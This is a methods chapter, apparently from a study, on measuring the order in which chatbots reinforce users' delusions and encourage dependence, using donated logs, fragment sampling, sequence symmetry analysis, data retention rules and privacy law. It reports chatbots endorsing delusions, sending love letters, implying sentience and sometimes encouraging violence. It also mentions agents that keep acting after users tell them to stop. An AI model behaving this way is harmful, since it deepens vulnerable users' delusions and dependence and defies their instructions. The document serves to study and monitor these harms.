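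## Order of events: whole chat logs against fragments

To tell which of two behaviours came first, an investigator needs their positions in the conversation as well as a count of joint cases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found that conversations with nearly the same overall intensity of a behaviour could differ greatly in how the behaviour developed from turn to turn. A whole log preserves that development, but a fragment often contains only one of the two behaviours, and when it contains both, it can show them in the wrong order.

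### What 19 donated logs show

The most detailed published evidence about the order of events comes from Moore and colleagues, who coded 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They recruited volunteers through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and received further logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI. Their 28 codes cover both user behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, and chatbot behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.

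Reading a log from the beginning can show how a situation arose. One participant was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, became attached to a recurring character and asked the chatbot to play it. The chatbot produced love letters, and the participant then developed romantic feelings. Ten messages from late in that log might show a mutual romance, but not that the chatbot's letters came before the participant's feelings.

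To study sequences across all the logs, the researchers treated each appearance of one code, X, as a trial. The trial succeeds if a second code, Y, appears at least once in the next three messages. They compared the share of successes with a baseline calculated from p, the overall share of messages with code Y:

baseline = 1 − (1 − p)³

They also added two imaginary trials at the baseline rate, a form of the shrinkage described earlier.

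According to the paper's text, as mentioned earlier, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user did. It was also 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The caption of the corresponding figure calls these numbers odds ratios, and the caption must be right. Chatbots sent about 210,000 of the messages and expressed romantic interest in 45,086 of them, or 21.5%, which gives a baseline of about 52%. No probability can be 7.4 times as high as that. Read as an odds ratio, 7.4 means a rise from about 52% to 89%, so the chatbot was about 1.7 times as likely to express romantic interest. For sentience, the rise is from about 56% to 83%, or 1.5 times. (The same calculation reproduces the 47.9% baseline that the paper gives for users treating the chatbot as a person.)

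The baseline is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge. It assumes that the three messages are independent, but messages with the same code tend to cluster. It also treats all three messages as chances for a chatbot code, although normally only two of the three messages after a user's message come from the chatbot. With two chances, the baseline for romantic interest falls to 38%, and 89% is about 2.3 times as high.

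Neither version shows that the user's message prompted the reply. The baseline averages over all participants, but romantic messages were concentrated in a few long logs. The chatbot's rate was 21.5% across all its messages, but the average of the participants' rates was only 9.1%. Suppose that in some logs the chatbot expressed romantic interest in 60% of its messages, regardless of what the user had just written. Any two of its messages in those logs would then include at least one such expression 84% of the time, close to the 89% observed. Also counting the three messages *before* each expression of interest by the user would test this explanation. If the chatbot's rate is just as high there, the two codes occur close together but in no particular order.

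A similar problem affects the finding that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The regression compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, where the number of messages left is proportional to the length of the whole conversation. The result therefore shows mainly that romantic messages appear in longer conversations, which might have become long for other reasons. Moore and colleagues say that such topics could either promote heavy engagement or result from it.

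The paper also gives two different rates for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence when users expressed violent thoughts, which they did in 82 messages. One passage gives 17%, but the introduction gives a third and a figure gives 33.3%. The same figure shows that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, and a summary on Moore and colleagues' project website repeats the figure's values. With the two imaginary trials included, 33.3% and 16.7% correspond to 28 and 14 of the 82 messages. The 17% is therefore almost certainly the rate of discouragement, reported for the wrong behaviour. The count of 28 is also uncertain, because human reviewers confirmed only 3 of 10 messages that the grader had labelled as encouraging violence.

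### What recruited logs cannot show

These logs cannot show how common any sequence is among chatbot users, because the participants came forward believing a chatbot had harmed them and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions. Two people supplied 48% of the messages, so averages within the sample also depend heavily on those two people.

The sample also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots in similar ways without harm. Even if every harmed user had received declarations of love from a chatbot, that would not show that the declarations caused the harm, since unharmed users might receive them just as often.

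Recruitment could also distort the order of events seen in the sample. People who feel a chatbot led them into a delusion are probably more likely to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots than people who already firmly held the delusion before they discussed it with a chatbot. The sample might then contain too many cases in which the chatbot started the sequence, even if each log is complete.

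Many of the logs were incomplete. Five participants supplied a single conversation. Eight supplied documents or PDF files without message times, though these can still preserve the order of messages. Even ChatGPT's own export needs interpretation, because editing a message or regenerating a reply creates a new branch, and the researchers had to keep one branch and discard the others. If a user regenerated a cautious reply until the chatbot agreed with a delusion, the analysed log would include the agreement but not the cautious replies before it.

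Within these limits, whole logs allow a stricter test than the three-message measure. The test is whether past events of one kind improve predictions of another kind that already take the second kind's own history into account. Economists call this Granger causality. *The Dynamics of Delusion* applied the idea to logs from the same 19 people, using a model in which each delusional message has a gradually fading influence on later messages.

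The model fit much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user (the test statistic was 2,988, and about 8 would have been significant). The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded faster, and after about two messages the chatbot's influence on the user was larger. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages halved every 2.5 chatbot messages. Further delusional messages kept renewing this influence, so its level remained correlated over gaps of up to 17 chatbot messages.

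An investigator could fit the same kind of model to two chatbot behaviours and estimate separately how strongly reinforcing a user's delusions predicts encouraging dependence later, and the reverse. This would be better evidence of influence than a high lift, but it would not prove causation. A user whose mental state worsened over an evening might prompt the chatbot to reinforce delusions first and encourage dependence later, even if the first reply did not contribute to the second.

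### How many pairs a fragment misses

Suppose a conversation has L turns, meaning replies by the chatbot, and a program keeps a random run of w consecutive turns. The run can start at any of L − w + 1 positions. If the chatbot reinforces a delusion at one turn and encourages dependence d turns later, the run contains both only if it starts early enough to include the first and late enough to include the second. There are w − d such starting positions, so

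probability of keeping both = (w − d) ÷ (L − w + 1)

In a chat of 50 turns, with events 8 turns apart, a run of 10 turns has a 2 ÷ 41, or about 5%, probability of containing both events. The probability that it contains a particular one of them is 10 ÷ 41, or about 24%. No run can contain both if the number of turns between one event and the other is at least the length of the run.

The formula assumes that every starting position is equally likely, that the run lies entirely within the conversation, and that the events are not too close to either end. In the example, the formula applies to the pair only if the first event falls between turns 2 and 41. The 24% for a single event applies only if that event falls between turns 10 and 41. An event at turn 1 appears in only one of the 41 possible runs, or 2.4%.

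These edge effects disappear if we average over all possible positions of the events. A run of w turns contains w − d of the L − d possible positions for a pair, so the average probability is (w − d) ÷ (L − d). For a single event it is w ÷ L. The table uses these averages for a 50-turn conversation.

| Events to capture | Run of 10 turns | Run of 20 turns | Run of 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 20% | 40% | 80% |
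| Two events, 1 turn apart | 18% | 39% | 80% |
| Two events, 8 turns apart | 4.8% | 29% | 76% |
| Two events, 20 turns apart | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Fragments miss more in longer conversations. In a conversation of 500 turns, a run of 10 contains a given event 2% of the time and both events of a pair 8 turns apart 0.4% of the time. Most conversations are much shorter. The median in Moore and colleagues' logs was 14 messages, or about seven replies, which a run of 10 turns would cover completely. But their longest conversation had 5,067 messages, and slow developments are most likely to occur in very long conversations like that one.

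Fragments also distort the measured association, because lift then depends on how close together the two behaviours occur as well as on how often the same conversations contain both. Suppose each behaviour occurs once in the conversations that contain it, all conversations have 50 turns, and the investigator keeps 10 consecutive turns from each. Each behaviour's rate falls to 20% of its value for whole conversations, so the joint rate expected by chance falls to 4% of its value. If the two behaviours are always 1 turn apart, the observed joint rate falls only to about 18% of its value, and lift is 4.6 times as high as in whole conversations. If they are always 20 turns apart, no fragment contains both and lift is zero.

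Weights can correct part of this. An investigator who knows the conversation's length and the fragment's position can calculate a design weight for each pair found. The weighted total is an unbiased estimate of the number of pairs with gaps shorter than w. Pairs with longer gaps can never enter the sample, so no weight can account for them.

Keeping scattered turns is worse for most purposes. If a program keeps each turn independently with a probability of 10%, it keeps both turns of a pair with a probability of only 1%, however far apart they are. Williams and colleagues labelled one turn per conversation, which excludes every pair that spans two turns.

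### How a fragment can reverse the order

Suppose the chatbot reinforces a delusion at turns 3 and 20 of a 50-turn conversation, and encourages dependence at turn 12. In the whole log, the reinforcement of the delusion comes first. A fragment covering turns 10 to 25 omits turn 3, so the encouragement of dependence appears to come first.

This would happen often in this conversation. Of the 35 possible 16-turn fragments, 11 contain both behaviours. Only three of those include turn 3 and show the correct order, while the other eight show dependence first. Of the 41 possible 10-turn fragments, three contain both behaviours, and two of those show the wrong order.

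The reversals occur because delusional replies recur and few fragments reach the opening turns. In the donated logs, chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, so a fragment from the middle of such a log would usually begin long after the first delusional reply. Labelling more fragments of the same length would make the estimate more precise, but the order would still be wrong.

Fragments can show what tends to happen soon after an event. The measure used by Moore and colleagues, for example, needs only a message and the three that follow it, so an investigator could estimate it from suitably weighted fragments of four or more messages. To find out which behaviour started first, the investigator would need the beginning of the conversation.

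### Sequence symmetry analysis

Drug safety researchers use a simple method called sequence symmetry analysis to compare the order of two events across many people. Jesper Hallas introduced it in a 1996 paper, *Evidence of Depression Provoked by Cardiovascular Medication*. A methodological review, *Assessment of Medication Safety Using Only Dispensing Data*, found 31 published studies that used the start of one medicine as a sign of a side effect from another. Sequence symmetry analysis was by far the most common of the designs in which people serve as their own controls.

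A typical application is to ACE inhibitors, blood pressure medicines that can cause a dry cough. If they didn't cause coughs, people who took both an ACE inhibitor and a cough medicine would be equally likely to start either one first, apart from changes in prescribing over time. If they do, more people will start the cough medicine second. *Sequence symmetry analysis graphic adjustment for prescribing trends* defines the crude sequence ratio as the number of people who started medicine B after medicine A, divided by the number who started B before A.

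Hendrix, Yasar and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis (PSSA) to assess prescribing cascades*, explain how to correct this ratio for trends. If doctors prescribe B more and more often, many people will start it after A for that reason alone. For each day m, let I be the number of people who started A on that day, and let "earlier" and "later" be the numbers of people who started B before and after it. The probability that B comes second when the two medicines are unrelated is

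P = sum over days of (I × later) ÷ sum over days of (I × (earlier + later))

The null ratio is P ÷ (1 − P), and the adjusted ratio is the crude ratio divided by the null ratio. An adjusted ratio above 1 means B follows A more often than the trends explain.

For chatbot behaviours, turn numbers can replace days. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to first reinforce a delusion at any point in a conversation, but first encourages dependence in the second half 70% of the time, perhaps because its tone becomes more familiar. If the behaviours are unrelated, 35% of conversations with both will have the delusion in the first half and the dependence in the second (0.5 × 0.7), and 15% will have the reverse (0.5 × 0.3). In the remaining 50%, both fall in the same half and either order is equally likely. The delusion therefore comes first in 60% of all conversations with both behaviours, which gives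 a null ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If the investigator finds 180 conversations with the delusion first and 60 with the dependence first, the crude ratio is 3 and the adjusted ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2.

The investigator should calculate the null ratio among conversations of similar length, because a short conversation cannot contain a late event. When both behaviours appear in the same reply, they have no order, so the investigator has to leave such replies out of the ratio and report them separately. Some drug studies similarly exclude people who started both medicines on the same day.

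Every person in the analysis had both events, so stable differences between people do not bias the ratio. *Detecting Potential Adverse Reactions of Sulpiride in Schizophrenic Patients* lists age, sex and genetic factors among these differences. For chatbots, a lonely user might be more likely to encounter both behaviours, which raises the lift but gives no reason for either to come first. Similarly, Hendrix and colleagues found that people started the cough medicine more often both shortly before and shortly after starting an ACE inhibitor, possibly because starting one medicine leads to more visits to the doctor. An increase on both sides largely cancels out in the ratio.

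Changes during the conversation do not cancel out. If a user's partner leaves halfway through a long exchange, the user may ask for a different kind of support, which may lead to the second behaviour. Hendrix and colleagues warn that such changes are a bigger problem when the analysis allows long gaps between the two events.

The method needs fewer cases than the tests for lift. If the two behaviours occur in the same order in every joint conversation, six conversations are enough for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test. For 80% power with a null ratio of 1, an investigator needs about 70 joint conversations to detect a ratio of 2, and about 30 to detect a ratio of 3. The method uses conversations with only one behaviour solely to estimate the trends.

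Classifier-flagged conversations can therefore be suitable for this purpose, even though they badly distort estimates of lift. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, reviewing the 100 that both classifiers flagged would yield 81 joint cases, enough to detect a ratio of 2. The selection does not bias the ratio if the classifiers are equally likely to catch a joint case in either order. If they catch 90% of the cases that begin with a delusion and 60% of those that begin with dependence, the ratio will be 1.5 times too high. Safeguards can also affect the ratio. For example, interrupting conversations after a delusional reply lowers it by preventing some cases in which dependence would have come second.

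Drug researchers need an identifier for each person, the date of each prescription, and enough history to know that a prescription was the person's first. For this, studies usually require a "washout" of 6 or 12 months without the medicine beforehand. Researchers also need complete follow-up after the first event, because the database will not record a second event if the person has left it.

A whole conversation meets the history requirement for events within that conversation, because it begins at turn 1. Earlier conversations with the same user may no longer exist. Fragments do not meet the requirement, and a washout may not help. In the example with delusions at turns 3 and 20, suppose the investigator accepts only 16-turn fragments whose first five turns contain neither behaviour. This rule excludes 8 of the 11 fragments that contain both behaviours, including all three with the correct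 order. The remaining three all show the wrong order.

Tests of the method in drug data have given mixed results. *The performance of sequence symmetry analysis as a tool for post-market surveillance* cites a validation against randomised trials that found high sensitivity and moderate specificity. Hendrix and colleagues cite a test of 165 pairs of medicines that allowed gaps of up to 12 months and found a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 93%. At 61% sensitivity, the method misses about four in ten real effects, so an adjusted ratio near 1 would be weak evidence that neither chatbot behaviour leads to the other. Nobody has measured these error rates for chat logs.

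### Ways to preserve the order

The simplest remedy is to sample whole conversations and label every turn. This requires no more labelling than other designs if the investigator samples fewer conversations. The next table compares the share of pairs kept by three ways of labelling a tenth of all turns, when every conversation has 50 turns.

| Turns labelled | Pairs 1 turn apart | Pairs 4 turns apart | Pairs 8 turns apart |
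|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn in a tenth of conversations | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 consecutive turns in every conversation | 8.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| A random tenth of all turns | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Labelling whole conversations captures ten times as many pairs as labelling the same number of scattered turns. It is less efficient for estimating the rate of a single behaviour per turn, because replies within a conversation resemble one another. A developer that needs both estimates could label one turn in most conversations and every turn in a random subset.

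An investigator could do less labelling than whole logs require by sampling as Williams and colleagues did. Each of their samples included everything in the conversation before the reply they labelled. If the investigator labelled the earlier replies as well, any sample that contained both behaviours would show correctly which came first, because it starts at turn 1. In the 50-turn example, a sample ending at a random turn would include both behaviours 78% of the time, but would miss pairs in which the second behaviour appears late. For live traffic, the investigator would also need to check that the same model wrote the earlier replies.

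When labelling everything is too expensive, an investigator can compare fragments around detected events with matched controls. Suppose a classifier finds 200 turns that encourage dependence, and people label the 10 turns before each one. They find a reinforced delusion in 30 of these fragments (15%). They also label the 10 turns before each of 200 control turns that do not encourage dependence, and find a reinforced delusion in 12 of those fragments (6%). Reinforced delusions are then 2.5 times as common shortly before encouragement of dependence as before the control turns.

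To find out which behaviour tends to come first, they repeat this for the 10 turns *after* each event. If 14 of the 200 fragments after encouragement of dependence contain a reinforced delusion, compared with 12 after the control turns, the association is mostly with delusions that come beforehand. The four sets of fragments require 8,000 labels. The method can miss effects that take more than 10 turns to appear, and the order can still be misleading if a delusion first appeared long before the fragment.

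Control turns can come from earlier in the same conversation, which keeps the user and much of the context the same. The case-crossover design in medicine similarly compares a person's exposure just before an event with their exposure at earlier dates. But if delusional replies become more common as conversations go on, earlier control turns will contain fewer of them for that reason alone. Control turns from other conversations on the same topic, at the same turn number, avoid this problem but involve different users. Using both kinds would show whether the result depends on the choice of controls.

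A third remedy is to store the position of every label. For each conversation, a company could keep a random identifier, the number of turns, and the turns at which its graders found each behaviour. This takes little space and preserves the order of labelled events after the company deletes the text. *The Dynamics of Delusion* fitted its model using only ordered yes-or-no labels, and its researchers plan to release data that contain no message text or times. They suggest that the same approach could expose less of people's private conversations when companies monitor for delusions or excessive attachment.

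Stored positions are useful only if the company labels all the turns or records which ones it labelled. Otherwise, an empty position could mean that the behaviour was absent or that nobody looked. Once the text is gone, the company also cannot relabel positions when a definition changes, and reviewers cannot check whether a labeller mistook fiction for real behaviour.

Labelling errors can reverse the order even in a complete log. The grader in *The Dynamics of Delusion* found 82% of the chatbot messages that human reviewers considered delusional. With that recall, it would have an 18% chance of missing the delusion at turn 3 in the example, and dependence would then come first in the stored positions. A false label near the beginning could cause the opposite error. Before the company deletes the text, people should check the earliest label for each behaviour in every joint conversation and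 read the turns before it for occurrences the grader missed.

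## Retention windows and links between conversations

A chatbot may reinforce a user's delusion in one conversation and encourage dependence in another weeks later. An investigator can count these as a pair only if both conversations are in storage at the same time and are known to come from the same person. Often the earlier conversation has already been deleted, or privacy rules prevent the investigator from linking the two.

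Suppose the delusional reply comes on 1 March and the reply encouraging dependence on 21 March, and the company deletes every conversation after 30 days. A snapshot of the logs from 10 March contains only the delusional reply, because the other has not happened yet. Statisticians call this right censoring. A snapshot from 5 April contains only the reply encouraging dependence, because the company deleted the earlier conversation on 31 March. Losing the start of a history like this is a form of left truncation. Only a snapshot taken between 21 and 31 March contains both replies.

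### What a 30-day snapshot misses

Suppose that pairs begin at a steady rate, that the snapshot covers the last W days, and that the later event always follows the earlier one after d days. The snapshot includes the earlier event if it happened within the last W days. It includes both only if the earlier event also happened at least d days ago, so

share of first events whose second event is also visible = (W − d) ÷ W

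With a 30-day window and a 20-day gap, this is 10 ÷ 30, or one third. If one pair begins each day, the snapshot includes the first events of 30 pairs but the second events of only 10 of them. It also includes the second events of 20 older pairs whose first events the company has deleted. Of the 50 pairs with at least one event in the snapshot, 10 appear as joint cases and 40 as users who encountered only one behaviour.

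| Gap between the events | 30-day window | 90-day window | 18-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 7 days | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 days | 33% | 78% | 96% |
| 60 days | 0% | 33% | 89% |
| 120 days | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The bottom row matters because slow cases may be typical of serious harm. In the real-world reports described earlier, symptoms lasted a median of four months.

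A short window also makes the gaps between the two behaviours look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all pairs are 2 days apart and half are 20 days apart, so the average gap is 11 days. If one pair of each kind begins every day, a 30-day snapshot shows 28 short-gap pairs and 10 long-gap pairs. The average visible gap is then 6.7 days, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the later behaviour nearly always follows within about a week.

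The investigator can correct this by giving each visible pair a weight of W ÷ (W − d). The short-gap pairs get a weight of 1.07 and the long-gap pairs a weight of 3, which restores each group to 30. But a pair with a 29-day gap would get a weight of 30, so a few such pairs could dominate the estimate, and weighting cannot recover pairs with gaps of 30 days or more.

The retention window changes the lift, as it does with fragments of a single conversation. If each affected user encounters each behaviour once in a year, a 30-day window captures about 8% of the cases of each behaviour, so the joint rate expected by chance falls to about 0.7% of its yearly value. If the two behaviours are always 20 days apart, the observed joint rate falls only to about 3% of its yearly value, and the lift is about four times as high as over the whole year. If they are always more than 30 days apart, the lift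 is zero. A lift measured over a month of each user's conversations is therefore not comparable with one measured over a year.

Searching the logs repeatedly recovers many of the lost pairs without keeping any text for longer. Two events 20 days apart are in storage together for 10 days, so searching every 10 days and recording the pairs found will catch every such pair. A daily search will catch every pair up to 29 days apart.

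### How unequal retention creates a false order

Companies often keep flagged conversations for longer than others. Suppose a classifier flags every conversation in which the chatbot reinforces a delusion, and the company keeps those conversations for two years and all others for 30 days. Suppose also that neither behaviour tends to come first, so for each of four gaps between the two conversations, two pairs begin every day, one with the delusion first and one with the dependence first.

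If the delusion came first, its conversation is still in storage, so the investigator sees the pair whenever the dependence occurred in the last 30 days, which gives 30 pairs whatever the gap. If the dependence came first, its conversation has to stay in storage until the delusion occurs, which leaves only 30 − d pairs for a gap of d days, or none if the gap is 30 days or more.

| Gap between the events | Visible pairs with delusion first | Visible pairs with dependence first |
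|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 30 | 28 |
| 10 days | 30 | 20 |
| 20 days | 30 | 10 |
| 60 days | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | **58** |

The delusion appears to come before dependence about twice as often as after it, although the true ratio is 1. With 178 pairs, the difference would be highly significant, and anyone running a sequence symmetry analysis would take it for a real effect. If the company had flagged dependence instead, dependence would have appeared to come first more often.

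The order would be wrong even if the classifier were perfect and the investigator reviewed every stored conversation. This problem differs from the bias that flags cause by selecting which conversations people review.

The simplest fix is to ignore every conversation more than 30 days old, including the flagged ones. This leaves 58 pairs in each order, so neither behaviour falsely appears to come first. But it also discards 62 real pairs, including every pair 60 days apart, so the investigator can't tell which behaviour comes first when the process is slow.

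### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The table shows the three companies' published retention rules as of late 2026. The rules come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its API documentation; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for businesses, *How long do you store my organization's data?*; and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Abuse monitoring* page.

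| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saved consumer chats** | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit, but the user can delete them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| **Chats the user deletes** | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified copies | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and policy violations | Gone, except those that human reviewers have read |
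| **Temporary or incognito chats** | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for business users, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| **Flagged or reviewed chats** | No fixed period | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| **API traffic** | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default | 55 days |

The problem of 30-day retention therefore mainly affects deleted chats, temporary chats and API traffic. Ordinary saved chats are often kept long enough to show both behaviours, even when they occur far apart in time. With Google's default retention period of 18 months, an investigator could see 78% of pairs in which the two behaviours occur 120 days apart.

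Anthropic's rules come closest to the example of unequal retention, because the company normally deletes API traffic within 30 days but can keep flagged text for two years. For customers with zero data retention, it does not store prompts or replies after answering, but it may still keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The stored logs for these customers would then contain only flagged sessions, and a pair with one unflagged session would be missing, whichever session came first. However, these flags mark violations of Anthropic's usage policy, and a reply that reinforces a delusion would not necessarily trigger a flag.

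Feedback also affects how long a conversation is kept, because Anthropic keeps data associated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for five years. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions became more common, especially after May 2025, but a change in who gave feedback could explain some of the rise. Ratings are also related to the behaviour itself, since rated conversations with this potential received a thumbs up more often than average.

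Users' own deletions may also be related to the behaviours. People who recover from a delusion might delete the conversations that fed it, while those who still believe it might keep theirs as proof, so the surviving logs would contain too few recoveries. Courts can also stop deletion, as in the *New York Times* lawsuit, when OpenAI was ordered to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order lengthens the retention window, so the measured joint rate could rise without any change in the chatbot.

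Storing chats for longer doesn't help link them to each other if the company removes the link to the user. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. A reviewer who reads two such chats can't tell whether the same person wrote them.

### Designs that read one transcript at a time

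Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not link a user's conversations, however long Anthropic stored them. If two events occur at random among a user's 20 conversations, they occur in the same one only 5% of the time, and a study of single transcripts misses the other 95%. The researchers argue that repeated distortions can compound, because people who act on false beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs.

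OpenAI and Anthropic have both decided that looking at one exchange at a time is inadequate for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. It extended the rule to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible customers use the Fable models without retention while it introduces a system for customers to store the monitoring data themselves.

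OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, using text that the customer either stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem. The company mentions both misuse by users and AI agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop.

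A similar system could check whether the AI reinforced a user's delusion in one conversation and encouraged dependence in another, then report only the totals for all users. Nobody has published such a count. The present system is also limited to business and API customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so it leaves out people on consumer ChatGPT plans, who are of most interest here.

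### Log-keeping duties and storage limits in European law

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 19) and the organisations that use them (Article 26) to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. A general chatbot that people turn to for company would probably fall outside the duties even after 2027. The duties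 concern records of a system's operation, which need not include the full text of conversations.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, though it sets no number of days. It allows longer storage for scientific research or statistics, with safeguards. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave the GDPR unaffected, so a company can't treat the six-month minimum as permission to keep every conversation indefinitely.

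On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council wants to keep the definition of personal data but clarify when it covers pseudonymised data (records with a code in place of a name). The same records could be personal data for a company that can identify the users, but not for an independent researcher who realistically cannot. The Council also supports a clearer definition of scientific research, with some exemptions. None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

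### The case for short retention

The conversations that an investigator would most like to keep are among the most private. They may describe paranoid beliefs, loneliness or a failing marriage, and they often include details about relatives and friends who never agreed to share them. Encryption and access controls make it less likely that a hacker will steal a conversation, an employee will read it or a court will order its disclosure, but only deletion rules these out.

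Nearly all of the risk would fall on people whose conversations are irrelevant to the study. At the GPT-5.4 rates, about 99.96% of turns neither reinforce a delusion nor encourage dependence. A company that extended retention from 30 days to two years would store about 24 times as much text at any moment. People who know that a company keeps all their conversations may also say less, including when they need help.

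OpenAI notes that its business customers handle health records and financial data, and that requiring them to let an AI provider keep this data instead of deleting it can conflict with their legal and security obligations.

Storing conversations for longer also adds less statistical information than one might expect. Daily searches of a 30-day window already find pairs less than 30 days apart, and many saved consumer chats remain available for much longer. The company already has those chats, but still needs to link and label them. An investigator should therefore have to show that a particular question requires storing more text, and that a less intrusive method would not answer it.

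### Remedies and their privacy costs

A company could store the labels described earlier for a user's whole history instead of for single conversations. It would choose users at random, have a grader label all their conversations before deletion, and store a random code for each user, the date of each conversation and any behaviours found. It would also need an entry for each conversation with neither behaviour. Anthropic's rules already allow something similar for flagged conversations, since it can keep classifier scores for up to five years after deleting the text.

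Labels contain far less information than a conversation, but they can still be sensitive. A record that a chatbot reinforced somebody's delusions on six dates in March reveals something about that person's mental health, and the company could probably trace the code back to an account. Replacing the codes every year would limit this risk, but it would also break the link between about 5% of pairs of conversations 20 days apart and about a third of those 120 days apart.

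The company could preserve more by inviting randomly chosen users to join a panel and let researchers keep all their conversations for, say, a year. Reviewers could then reread the text, and keeping every conversation for the same period would prevent the false order described above. If each behaviour affected 1% of users during that year, a panel of about 11,000 would have 80% power to detect a lift of 5. If each affected 0.1%, the panel would need about 1.1 million people.

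The people who agree to join the panel may differ from those who refuse. If users who encounter both behaviours are half as likely to join as other users, perhaps because they distrust the company, the panel will show about half the true joint rate. The investigator can partly check this by comparing the rate of short-gap pairs in the panel with the rate in the 30-day logs of all users. Panel members may also write differently because they know that researchers will read their chats. It is doubtful whether somebody in the middle of a delusion can give meaningful consent, so the study would need a way for people to withdraw and a plan for helping users in danger.

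The company could also keep all conversations from a random group of users for as long as it keeps flagged ones. This avoids the bias from volunteering, but it reduces the privacy of people who did not choose to take part. The company should select users rather than individual conversations. Keeping a random 1% of unflagged conversations would preserve both conversations in only 1 in 10,000 unflagged pairs, compared with 1 in 100 if the company kept everything from 1% of users.

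The group may have to be larger than 1% of users. In the earlier example, one pair with a 60-day gap begins each day in each order, so two years of logs from 1% of users would contain about 13 complete pairs. Detecting that one order is twice as common as the other takes about 70 pairs, which would require keeping all logs from about 5% of users.

Recording when and why each conversation was deleted reveals much less about users than keeping the conversation itself. The record could contain only the user's random code, the dates of the conversation and its deletion, and whether the user, the schedule or a legal rule caused the deletion. Suppose 1,000 users encounter encouragement of dependence, and the remaining logs show an earlier reinforced delusion for 50 of them. Without deletion records, the investigator would report 5%. If the records show that 200 of the other 950 users had deleted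 earlier conversations, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. If none of the 50 had deleted any, the share among the 800 users with complete logs is 6.25%. The investigator could apply that figure to all 1,000 users only by assuming that users delete conversations for reasons unrelated to the delusion.
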